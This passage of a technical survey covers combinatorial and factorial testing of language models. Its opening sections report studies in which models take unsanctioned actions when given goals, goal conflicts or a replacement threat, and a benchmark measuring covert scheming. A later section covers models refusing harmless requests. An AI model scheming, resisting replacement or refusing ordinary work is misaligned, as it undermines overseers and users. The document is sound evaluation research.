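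Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. They included whether the prompt gave the model a goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted, and whether the model faced replacement. The six non-strategic factors included instructions to avoid misaligned actions or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. The factors had between two and eight levels, giving about 7.4 million combinations in an environment that used all twelve. The study averaged about 2,500 samples for each pair of model and environment, too few to test every combination.

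The researchers drew the levels independently but not evenly, because they wanted more samples where they expected more unsanctioned behaviour. A goal conflict was present 75% of the time, for example, while some instructions appeared only 5% of the time. They then fitted a main-effects regression:

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Each c is the amount one factor's level contributes. When the researchers pooled data, they gave each model-environment pair its own b but kept the factors' effects the same across pairs. They acknowledged that letting the effects vary would be more principled, but said this would require many more environments.

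#### The guard against circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically showed no unsanctioned behaviour. The researchers had to change the environments until some appeared. This created a risk of *circular analysis*, which means choosing a test because of a result and then using the same test to explain that result.

Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which the model faces replacement, and the true rate of bad behaviour is 2% in all of them. With 50 runs of each, there is an 80% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 6% or more. If the tester picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 2%. The threat will seem to have caused the behaviour, although it had no effect and the first result was luck. Real differences between versions can also mislead. If the tester rewords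 a scenario until it produces the bad behaviour with the threat present, the wording may suit that setting better than the one without the threat.

To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change to an environment on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They kept changes that raised the average rate across combinations, so the tuning favoured any one level of a factor less strongly. This protection was incomplete because some levels were drawn more often and had more influence on the tuning, which could make the rarer levels look less harmful than they are. The researchers thought this was a minor limitation. Testing this way also does not make the environments typical, so the overall rate of unsanctioned behaviour, 21% of samples, is not an estimate for ordinary use.

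#### Results

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Goals and goal conflicts raised unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a significant effect. Strategic and non-strategic factors had about equal explanatory power. Strategic factors accounted for between 30% and 70% of the total explanatory power for most of the 17 models with enough data, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

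More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of that pattern came from one environment, in which an assistant handles emails about buying computer chips. When the researchers left out this environment and three others where the behaviour might have been well intentioned, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. Irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models but reduced it in Meta's. Both results are interactions in a broad sense, because a factor's effect depended on the environment or the model.

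The researchers counted how often each factor had a significant effect but did not correct for the number of comparisons. An on/off factor allows one comparison between levels, while the date, which has eight levels, allows 28. They point out that factors with many levels therefore reach significance more often.

#### What the study says about interactions

The main regression contained no interactions between the 12 factors. The researchers expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and harder to estimate, and thought many would average out across models and environments. They ran one exploratory test of whether the fact that an action would succeed had a larger effect when the model had a goal, when nobody was going to review its actions, or when it received particular instructions about reasoning. They found no significant interactions and didn't test any others.

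These are good reasons for a study of main effects to stop there, but they don't show that the factors combine additively. Some of the most plausible interactions are among the untested pairs. For example, a conflict over goals might matter much more when the prompt has given the model a goal, and the main-effects regression would include part of that joint effect in its estimate for each factor.

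For only a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers also ran some combinations of factors 30 times each to check how well the regression fit. On average, a version with extra environment-specific factors explained roughly half as much variation as the best possible prediction from the factors would. Interactions may account for some of the rest, but so may details that the regression left out. In one environment, the random choice of documents for the model to review seemed to make a large difference.

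Readers could use the published data to answer questions about interactions that the study did not address. Because the researchers drew the factors independently, nearly every pair of levels occurs many times in the pooled data. Two levels that each appeared 5% of the time would occur together in about 1,600 of the 628,653 samples if every environment used both factors.

For a single model in a single environment, the same two levels would occur together only about six times. Pairs of common levels would occur more often, but still not often enough to detect modest effects. With 2,500 samples and a 20% rate of unsanctioned behaviour, an interaction between goal conflict and human review would have to change the odds by a factor of about two to have an 80% chance of being detected, or about four if the rate were 5%. The samples contain almost no information about interactions where the behaviour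 never occurred, as was the case for GPT-5 in ten of the 11 environments.

Researchers could gain statistical power in a new analysis by pooling data across models and environments while allowing each interaction to vary between them. They should name the factor pairs of interest in advance and test the strongest results in new environments.

### Other factorial studies of language models

Gan and colleagues found the clearest sign of a large interaction in these studies. Their main experiment varied the task, the perspective, the model's assigned role and the emotional tone one at a time from a baseline. Because this could not show interactions, they analysed a separate full factorial design with three tasks and two levels of each of the other three factors. They used 200 statements and seven models to test the resulting 24 combinations.

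The type of task explained 8.7% of the variance in whether models chose the stereotyped answer, tone explained 1.0%, and the interaction between them explained 4.7%. A tester who looked only at main effects would have dismissed tone, although its effect depended considerably on the task. The interaction's share ranged from 1.9% to 11.3% between models. Gan and colleagues present these figures as descriptions of the tasks and tones they deliberately chose, not as estimates of how common interactions are. The figures also come from yes-or-no answers, so part of the interaction could disappear if the analysis used log-odds.

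In *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis*, Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2025) propose a method for analyzing existing benchmarks. The tester lists the factors that describe the subject of each prompt, its wording and the model, checks which combinations the benchmark covers, and then looks for interactions and for subgroups with unusually strong bias. They demonstrate the method on *SocialStigmaQA* and note that earlier analyses of such benchmarks compared only one to three factors at a time. Checking coverage first is sensible because a regression can estimate the effect of a missing combination only by assuming how the factors combine.

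A third approach is to build the factors into new scenarios. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios to study scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing a misaligned goal. They varied whether the model had a long-term goal, whether it was under pressure, how much guidance it received and what monitoring the prompt described. These factors have 36 possible combinations, but the study used seven main setups, so it can't estimate most of the interactions between them.

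Goal and pressure do form a complete two-by-two design. With neither, the rate of scheming was between 22% and 32% across models. A goal alone raised it to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which the paper gives exact figures. Pressure alone added between 2 and 8.5 percentage points, but it added little when a goal was present. Ruan and colleagues don't estimate the interaction, and the smaller effect of pressure when there is a goal is weak evidence of one, because it could appear even if the two effects were additive in log-odds. In that case, pressure that raised the rate from 25% to 30% without a goal would raise it only from 78% to 82% with one.

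How the researchers selected scenarios also makes the effect of goals hard to measure. They first ran each scenario with a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept it only if at least one of four models schemed. Removing the goal from scenarios chosen this way should lower the scheming rate somewhat even if goals have no effect, which is the circularity that Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid. Selection by itself is unlikely to explain a difference of about 50 points, but it probably inflates the estimate.

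The automated judge adds further uncertainty. Compared with human labels, it had an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. These three figures are possible together only if the judge labelled every case as scheming, so the comparison gives no evidence that it can recognize harmless behaviour. If false alarms are more common in some setups than in others, the difference could look like an effect of the factors.

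## Covering combinations when there are too many to test

A factorial experiment measures how much each combination of biases matters on average. Finding an input that makes the model fail takes far fewer runs, because one wrong answer proves that the failure exists. Software testers search for such inputs with *covering arrays*. A covering array of *strength* t is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once.

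### How a covering array works

The four runs 000, 011, 101 and 110 form a covering array of strength two, which means that any two of the three factors take all four joint settings (both off, only the first on, only the second on, both on) somewhere in the set. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses the same four runs to test three on-off switches. If two factors at particular levels are enough to cause an error, one of the four runs will show it. An error that needs all three factors on occurs only in 111, which is not in the set, so the model would pass every test.

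The savings grow quickly with more biases. Seven inputs can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair among twelve biases. The first input carries no bias, which covers the case where both are absent. Each bias appears in a different set of four of the other six inputs, which is possible because there are 15 such sets. Any two of these sets overlap, since four plus four is more than six, so every two biases occur together in at least one input. The sets are the same size but not identical, so each bias also occurs without the other. Some groups of three biases may never occur together, but there are at most eight of these among the 220 possible groups.

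Higher strengths cost more. In an example from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's guide, 13 tests cover every triple among ten on/off settings of a word processor, compared with 1,024 tests for every combination. In general, the number of tests is proportional to

v^t · log n

for n factors with v levels each. Adding factors therefore costs little, while raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by about v. Choosing tests at random is less efficient. For ten factors with four levels each, an array of 151 tests covers every triple, while random tests need more than 900.

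A test can include a failing pair and still pass. In the seven-input array, the six biased inputs contain eight biases each on average. Suppose the model's margin starts at 3 and two biases subtract 2 each, which is enough for an error. If a third bias in the same input favours the correct answer and adds 2, the margin ends at 1 and the test passes. Having eight biases in one input also makes it harder to keep the correct answer unchanged. With only twelve biases, it may be better to test each pair by itself. That takes 66 joint inputs per item instead of six, but no other bias can hide a failure, and each failure shows which pair caused it.

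### Finding a failure and estimating an effect

A design can be good for finding failures but bad for estimating effects. Model Y in the previous section made errors 30% of the time, rising to 70% when B and C were both on. Because of aliasing, a tester who used the four runs to estimate effects would wrongly conclude that A reduced errors. But B and C are both on in one of those runs, 011, so a tester who was only looking for failures would see the 70% error rate.

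A covering array gives little information about the size of effects. Seven inputs are too few to separate twelve main effects and 66 pairwise interactions. The large fractional design in the previous section can separate them, but it uses 256 combinations. The share of an array's tests that fail also doesn't estimate risk, because the array gives rare and common combinations similar weight. A failing test is a reason to investigate further. With some larger arrays, testers can also identify which combination caused the failure.

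### How many factors software failures involve

A covering array is useful only if most failures need no more factors than its strength. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, looked for evidence in records of real failures. They read 329 error reports from a large NASA database system and counted how many conditions had to be true for each failure to occur. For example, a microwave oven controller that fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes has a count of two. They compared the results with earlier counts for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's guide later added two more systems:

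| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
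| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planted the errors in the last column, while the failures in the other columns occurred naturally. No failure needed more than six conditions, and according to NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, updated in 2025, nobody has since found one that does. But testing only pairs would have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures, depending on the system.

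Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. The guide calls this pattern the *interaction rule*. This may be because programs contain few complicated conditions. For example, faulty code might run only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, so the failure depends on just those two factors. Of 7,685 such decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on one or two.

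These records probably make failures look simpler than they are. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and complicated failures are harder to document. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that bugs that are difficult to reproduce tend to involve more factors. However, some of the high counts may be too high, because the researchers included doubtful conditions when a browser or server report did not make clear which ones mattered.

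If no failure in a system takes more than t factors to trigger, testing every combination of t factors is nearly as good as testing everything. In their 2004 study, Kuhn and colleagues say this holds only if each factor has few distinct values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. They add that nobody can know t in advance. A tester can only estimate it from the failure history of similar systems and leave some margin.

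### Option order in multiple-choice questions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues applied a related kind of array, the *sequence covering array*, to the order of answer options. Four options have 24 possible orders. The array selects a few of these so that any three options appear in every relative order. Six are enough: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. For instance, crossing out D in each leaves ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB, which are all six orders of A, B and C.

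They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, on eight subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. A question counted as inconsistent if any of the six new orders changed which option the model chose, whether or not the choice was correct. The share of inconsistent questions ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. Marketing also had the highest accuracy, 88% with the original order, so a good score did not mean that the answers were stable.

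In four of the subjects, the study also ran all the other orders. The six orders from the array had found 78% to 100% of the questions that the full set of 23 new orders showed to be inconsistent. This is a good result for a quarter of the work, but six random orders might have done as well, and the study did not make that comparison. If five of the 23 new orders change the answer to a question, six chosen at random will include at least one of those five 82% of the time.

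The array also doesn't put every option in every position, which a tester might want because earlier studies found that models are more likely to choose options in particular positions. In the six new orders, options A and D are never third, and B and C are never second. The tester could put every option in every position by using the four orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC instead. This takes fewer tests but leaves out many relative orders. A covering array covers only the combinations that the tester has defined, so the choice of factors matters as much as the array.

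Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same order. If an answer had a 5% chance of changing for no reason in each test, 26% of questions would show at least one change in six tests. Some of the inconsistency they reported may therefore have nothing to do with order. They suggest that arrays for language models may need to include each combination more than once.

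### What M3-Test found after the single tests passed

A covering array leaves out most combinations, and usually nobody checks what the omitted ones would have shown. In M3-Test (November 2026), Wan and Wang made that check possible by running every combination in a large library. They could then replay any smaller set of tests and count the failures it missed.

The library covers 1,500 questions about photographs. It has five kinds of image change (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five kinds of text change (typing errors, neighbouring keys, look-alike characters, spacing and punctuation, and upper or lower case). Each kind has four strengths, which gives 20 image changes, 20 text changes and 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. Including the unchanged image and text gives 21 × 21 = 441 versions of each question. Each of the four models answered every version, producing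 2.6 million answers in total.

The text edits don't change question words, directions, negations or anything containing a digit. Two people checked 300 edited questions and found that all kept their meaning, so changes to the correct answer are less of a concern here than with paraphrases.

Wan and Wang first selected the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 single tests, so any later failure on these questions is a joint failure. They then counted how many of these questions failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. The last two columns of the table below show the failures a tester would still miss after running a limited set of combinations and accepting only the questions that passed.

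| Model | Questions that passed all single tests | Failed under some combination | Accepted after the 25 strongest combinations but fail elsewhere | Accepted after 100 equal-strength combinations but fail elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 14.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 11.4% | 7.0% |

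Qwen2.5-VL failed 155 of its 540 questions under at least one combination. The 25 strongest combinations, which pair each kind of image change with each kind of text change at full strength, exposed 92 of the 155. A tester who ran only those 25 would accept the remaining 448 questions, but the model would fail 63 of them under a combination the tester had not run. The 25 tests therefore cut the share of vulnerable questions by about half, from 28.7% of all questions to 14.1% of the accepted ones.

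The strongest combinations miss so much partly because a stronger change does not include the weaker ones. Typing errors at the highest strength may corrupt different words than those at the second-highest, and a brightness change may lighten the photograph at one strength and darken it at another. Combining the strongest image changes with the second-strongest text changes exposed more than half of the Qwen2.5-VL questions that the 25 strongest combinations had missed.

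The share of questions with some harmful combination would probably be higher than 26% to 29% with a larger library of image and text changes. When Wan and Wang kept only three kinds of image change and three kinds of text change, the average share fell to 16.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL. The share was still rising as they added the last kinds of change.

### Choosing which combinations to run first

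Few testers can run 400 combinations per question, so the order matters. Wan and Wang compared several ways to choose 25 and measured the share of affected questions that each one found:

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
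| Strongest first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Most harmful to the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

These comparisons skip duplicates, which arise when an edit leaves a short question unchanged. Skipping them is why testing in strongest-first order finds slightly more here than testing the 25 strongest combinations alone.

The covering arrays beat random choice by 6 to 15 percentage points, but for every model, running the strongest combinations first did better than even the best of the 64 arrays. The arrays had four factors: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. Each array combined every kind of image change with every kind of text change, but often at less than full strength. The strongest-first order covers the same 25 pairings at full strength. That the strongest changes found more failures fits the threshold model, in which larger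 pushes are more likely to take the margin below zero.

The arrays also could not guarantee finding these failures. A failure that needs a light blur and moderately corrupted text depends on all four factors, and a strength-two array covers only pairs. A tester could instead treat each image change at each strength as one level of a single factor, and do the same for the text. Covering every pair would then require all 400 combinations. The tester could truthfully report covering "all pairs" in both cases.

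The best orders came from previous results. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they caused failures in three of the models, then used that order to test the fourth model on different photographs. This order found about 80% of the affected questions for both Qwen models, almost as many as an order learned from the tested model itself. The learned order's advantage over the strongest-first order was greatest when few tests were possible. With ten combinations per question, the learned order found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions and the strongest-first order found about 30%. With 200, they were nearly equal.

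Each Qwen model's order was based partly on results from the other, and the two models may have similar weaknesses. But the learned order worked about as well for LLaVA-1.5, which is from a different family. For BLIP-2, the improvement over strongest-first was only five points and could be due to chance. All the models were also tested with the same library of changes, so the result doesn't show that an order would transfer to new kinds of change.

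A learned order makes sense mainly for organizations that already have test results from other models. Testing 300 questions with 25 combinations each took 10,000 to 13,000 calls, including the single tests, but collecting the results from the other three models took another 327,000 to 420,000. Even 25 well-chosen tests miss some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25, 7.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.5% for Qwen3-VL failed another test in the library.

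### Predicting combinations without running them

TestifAI, the system that Arif and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a model's results under one or two changes to predict how accurate it will be under three or four. Arif and colleagues tested it on five small classifiers. Four classified images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, and one judged whether two questions meant the same thing.

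Each change could be absent or applied at one of five strengths, so three changes have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations: one with no change, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI runs the 91 with at most two changes and predicts the other 125, which avoids 58% of the runs. With four changes there are 1,296 combinations, and it needs to run only 171. It can reduce the work further by stopping a test once the accuracy has settled.

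TestifAI uses a *random forest*, a set of decision trees, because the changes often don't act independently. If they did, multiplying the separate accuracies would be enough. Each tree groups tests with similar strengths and predicts the group's average result, and the forest averages the trees' predictions.

The forest's error in predicting average accuracy was below 7%. When Arif and colleagues divided the 216 combinations into regions, the error reached 10.9 percentage points in the region where all three changes had a strength of at least three. That region is the most demanding test because none of its combinations were in the training data. More than 90% of the predictions for individual combinations were within ten points of the true accuracy, but that figure includes the 91 combinations used for training. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 new combinations, up to 17% of those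 predictions were off by more than ten points. Arif and colleagues also used some real three-way results to choose the forest's settings, so the predictions did not depend entirely on smaller combinations.

A forest also cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest one in its training tests, because it only averages the results of those tests. If the worst pair of changes leaves the model 60% accurate, the forest will predict at least 60% for any three changes. In the extreme case, a model might fail only when all three changes are present, as in the missing run 111. The model would then make no errors in the 91 training tests, and the forest would predict perfect accuracy for the other 125. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that such effects would make their system's predictions wrong, and they recommend running a modest number of three-way tests when a tester suspects them.

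The approach worked well for average accuracy, however. The forest's predictions were worse when it was trained on the same number of tests chosen at random from all combinations. Apparently, most of what determines average accuracy under three changes already appears under one or two.

### Why a correct average can leave a request unprotected

TestifAI shows that tests with one or two changes predict the results of larger combinations, and M3-Test shows that questions that pass their tests often fail under combinations nobody ran. These findings are compatible because the papers measure different things. TestifAI's forest receives only the strengths of the changes and whether the model was right, with no information about the photograph or question. It therefore makes the same prediction for every input at given strengths and cannot identify which inputs will fail.

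Even a perfect forecast of every average would not solve this, because many questions can be affected even when the failure rate is low. Qwen2.5-VL's failure rate of 0.51% could come from three questions that fail under nearly every combination, or from all 540 questions failing under about two combinations each.

If failures had fallen independently across questions and combinations at this rate, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one, but only 28.7% did. Those questions failed under an average of seven combinations each, probably because their margins were small from the start. This concentration makes vulnerable questions easier to find. Suppose a question has 200 distinct combinations and the tester runs 25 at random. If only one combination causes an error, the tester has a 12.5% chance of finding it, and if five do, the chance of finding at least one is 49%.

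The averages help a tester decide where to look. Both Qwen models failed most often on blurred photographs with neighbouring-key errors, in 4.0% and 2.4% of the cases where the model had passed both single tests. A developer could fix that weakness or test for it first.

Predicting failures on a particular question requires data from that question. Where scores are available, the tester can use the 41 margins from the original and single tests to predict the margins for all 400 combinations by adding the separate effects, without running the model again. The tester could then run the combinations with the lowest predicted margins first. This might work well, since adding the separate effects was enough to predict most of the joint failures that Duan and colleagues classified. But their calculation used the wrong answer that the model gave to the joint input, which a tester would not know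 in advance. The tester would have to use the most likely wrong answers from the single tests instead, and some predicted failures would be false alarms.

### Which assumptions carry over from software testing

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers of ordinary software check explicit rules, while a neural network's behaviour is learned and less certain. This difference weakens several assumptions behind covering arrays.

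The limit of six factors is the least likely to carry over to language models. In ordinary software, the number of conditions that guard a piece of faulty code limits how many factors a failure needs. In a language model, small biases can add up until the answer is wrong. If the correct answer's margin starts at 3.75 and each bias subtracts 0.5, any seven biases leave the answer correct and any eight cause an error. Testing every combination of six would not guarantee finding that error, but a single input that carries all the biases would reveal it. It therefore makes sense to add one input to any array for each wrong answer, carrying all the biases that favour that answer so that none of them cancel.

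In *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) looked for something like the interaction rule in machine learning. They measured how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction and searched for the smallest set that determined it. Across three datasets and three kinds of simple classifier, a subset of the features was enough for most predictions. This is weak evidence for language models, because the classifiers worked with tables of data, such as people's ages and jobs. One of the three, logistic regression, normally just adds up its features' contributions, so its result may only mean that a few contributions are large.

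Software testers usually also assume that a failing combination fails every time. If a combination makes a language model err on 30% of calls, a single test will miss the problem 70% of the time, and the tester needs nine calls to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. Repeating every test in an array takes many calls, so it makes more sense to run each combination once or a few times and then repeat the suspected failures, as VLTest does with commercial models.

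Testers of ordinary software often divide a continuous setting into a few ranges and test one value from each, assuming that all values in a range behave alike. This seems reasonable for average accuracy, and Arif and colleagues say that a few coarse strengths often capture the trend. But it can fail badly for single requests, as the missed failures at neighbouring strengths in M3-Test show. A bias in a text has no natural scale, so testing several wordings of each bias is probably more useful than covering larger combinations with only one wording per bias.

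Coverage also has to be complete for each question. A language model has a different margin on every question, so a combination that is harmless on one can cause an error on another. In an ordinary program, a combination that passes once has usually been tested adequately, because the program contains one set of faults. A tester with 100 questions and an array of 25 tests might reduce the number of model calls by running only one test on each question. This would cover every pair across the whole set and could show which pairs are harmful in general, but it would test only one combination per question. To support claims about particular questions, the tester would have to run all 25 tests on each of them.

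Coverage remains useful as a record of what a tester has and has not tried. For ordinary software, it also helps predict how well tests will work. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it finds. For models, the M3-Test results suggest that choosing tests by coverage works better than choosing them at random, but worse than choosing them based on which changes are strong or have caused failures before.

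All the models in these experiments were small or old. The four in M3-Test had between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, TestifAI's were simple classifiers, and the option-order study used only GPT-3.5 Turbo. We don't know how often joint failures would affect today's largest models. Higher accuracy doesn't rule them out. Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate overall than LLaVA-1.5 under combined changes, but it failed the joint test more often, by 0.4 percentage points, on the cases where all four models had passed the original and both single tests.

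## Tracing one error to the biases that produced it

Suppose a model checking expense claims approves one that breaks the rules. Five features of the input might have biased it towards approval. The user suggested approving the claim (A), the claimant is a senior manager (B), the model had just approved several other claims (C), the justification is unusually long (D), and the instructions list "approve" as the first option (E). The tester wants to know which of these produced the error.

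The most useful answer is a list of *minimal failing sets*, which are groups of biases that together produce the error, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. One error can have several such sets. Here they might be {A, B} and {A, C, D}, meaning that the user's suggestion misleads the model when combined with either the claimant's seniority or both the earlier approvals and the long justification.

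### Finding every minimal failing set

1. Reproduce the error. Save the whole input, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the model's settings, and check that the model gives the same wrong answer again.
2. Make a clean version with neutral text in place of every suspected bias. If the model still gets it wrong, the list of suspects is missing something that can cause the error alone.
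3. Remove the biases from the full input one at a time, as Anthropic's engineers did with lines of a system prompt. If no single removal corrects the answer, remove them in groups.
4. Add the biases to the clean version one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger groups. Skip any group that contains a known failing set, because it can't be minimal.
5. Repeat the calls if the model's answers vary.

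For the expense claim, these steps take 15 of the 32 possible combinations:

| Biases present | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | right |
| All five | wrong |
| All except A | right |
| All except B; all except C; all except D; all except E | wrong each time |
| A | right |
| A and B | wrong |
| A and C; A and D; A and E | right each time |
| A, C and D | wrong |
| A, C and E; A, D and E | right each time |

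Removing A saves the most work. If the model is right with all four of the other biases present, it should also be right with fewer of them, so every minimal failing set must include A. The tester can then keep A present for the rest of the search. When a minimal failing set is a pair, as {A, B} is, the tester can confirm it with the four matched inputs.

This shortcut assumes that adding a bias never corrects an error. If E favoured rejection, the model might be wrong with only B, C and D present but right once E was added. The tester should therefore first measure which answer each bias favours, and handle any that favour the correct answer separately.

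### Delta debugging when there are many suspects

A long prompt might contain a hundred suspicious sentences, far too many to try in every combination. Software testers have an algorithm called *delta debugging* for this problem. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) applied it to a crash in the Mozilla web browser. In 139 automatic runs, the algorithm cut the 95 user actions that led to the crash down to 3, and an 896-line web page down to the one line responsible.

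The algorithm splits the input in half and tests each half. If neither half produces the failure alone, the algorithm splits the input into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the input with one piece removed at a time. Whenever a smaller input produces the failure, the search continues with that input.

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the same paper, has an example with eight elements, in which the failure needs elements 1, 7 and 8. If the elements are sentences in a prompt, the search goes as follows:

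| Sentences kept | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | right both times | Split into four pairs |
| 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | right each time | Remove one pair at a time instead |
| 3–8 | right | Restore 1 and 2 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | wrong | Drop 3 and 4 for good |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | wrong | Drop 5 and 6 for good |
| 1; 2; 7; 8 | right each time | Remove one sentence at a time |
| 2, 7, 8 | right | Restore 1 |
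| 1, 7, 8 | wrong | Drop 2 for good |
| 1, 8; 1, 7 | right both times | Stop, since 7 and 8 alone were already right |

This takes 17 different inputs, compared with 256 possible combinations. The number of tests depends heavily on the failure. For n elements, Zeller gives a worst case of n² + 3n tests, which is 10,300 for a hundred sentences. If one sentence causes the failure regardless of what else is present, the search needs only about 2 log₂ n tests, or about 13 for a hundred sentences. *AutoDiDact* (2026) describes later variants, including one that uses a probabilistic model to choose what to delete.

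The algorithm guarantees only that removing any *one* remaining element makes the failure disappear. The failure might still occur if two are removed together. For example, one sentence might introduce a colleague and another might give her opinion. Deleting only one could make the prompt confusing enough to produce a request for clarification, while deleting both could leave the original error intact. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the descriptions that help an AI agent choose a skill, avoids this problem by assuming that adding text to a sufficient description never makes it insufficient.

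Delta debugging also returns only one failing set. Zeller suggests removing that set and searching again. He did this with compiler options that prevented a crash. The first search found one option and the second found another, and the other 29 did not prevent the crash. This worked because each of the two options was sufficient on its own. When sets overlap, removing a whole set can hide another. If the first search of the expense claim finds {A, B}, removing both leaves C, D and E, which are harmless without A. The tester should instead remove one member at a time. With only B removed, the error remains, and a new search finds {A, C, D}.

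The search can also end at a different failure from the original. When Zeller shortened random inputs that crashed the text formatter NROFF, one shrank to a few characters, but the shortened input crashed the program in a different place. When the crash had to occur in the same place, more than 50 characters remained. With a language model, the tester should count a result as a failure only if the model gives the original wrong answer.

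*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to harmless requests that language models refuse. In its example, a model refuses to explain how to "kill a python process", the search narrows the cause to "kill", and the model answers once "terminate" replaces it. Across two benchmarks, rewriting only the fragment the search found reduced refusals by an average of 69%. The fragments were therefore involved in most of the refusals, but the researchers warn against treating a fragment as the unique root cause, because the same prompt may contain others.

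Their results also show how much the surrounding text matters. A fragment that caused a refusal by itself often failed to cause one reliably in a new, harmless prompt, so they usually combined two fragments. Deleting text can also change the request. The fragment "Create misleading" came from a question about an email for security training, but it no longer mentions the training, so the right response may be different. Replacing suspicious text with neutral text is therefore safer than deleting it.

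### When the tests must be fixed in advance

In delta debugging, each test depends on the previous result, so the method can't be used if, for example, people will grade all the answers in one batch. The tests in a covering array can be fixed in advance, but they may show only that some combination fails, not which one. *Locating arrays* and *detecting arrays* add tests so that the pattern of failures identifies the combination.

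*Constrained Locating Arrays and Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, 2022) compares covering, locating and detecting arrays on a shopping app with four settings and 48 permitted combinations. The covering array has 12 tests, the locating array 17 and the detecting array 24. Suppose the app fails whenever a $50 order has a domestic address. In the covering array, two tests fail, and six pairs of settings appear only in those tests, so any of the six could be responsible. In the locating array, three tests fail, and the faulty pair is the only one that appears in all three and in no other test.

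A locating array for one faulty pair puts each pair in a different set of tests, except for pairs that the app's rules make inseparable. But two faulty pairs together can cause the same tests to fail as a third pair would alone. If $50 orders fail with same-day delivery and also fail with Mastercard, the same three tests in the locating array fail as before, so the tester would blame the domestic address and rule out both real faults.

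A detecting array prevents this. For any two combinations, it has a test that includes the first without the second, unless the rules make such a test impossible. The tester crosses off every combination that appears in a passing test and suspects the rest. In Jin's example, this leaves both real faults and one harmless pair, a $50 order with a gift card. The tester can't rule out that pair because the app allows gift cards only with same-day delivery. With a detecting array, the tester never crosses off a faulty combination, even if there are more faults than planned for (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021, *Constrained Detecting Arrays*). By contrast, there is no known efficient way to analyse the results of a locating array, according to Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2024) in *Detecting arrays for effects of multiple interacting factors*. They also construct detecting arrays with several distinguishing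 tests for each combination, which should help when a result is inaccurate.

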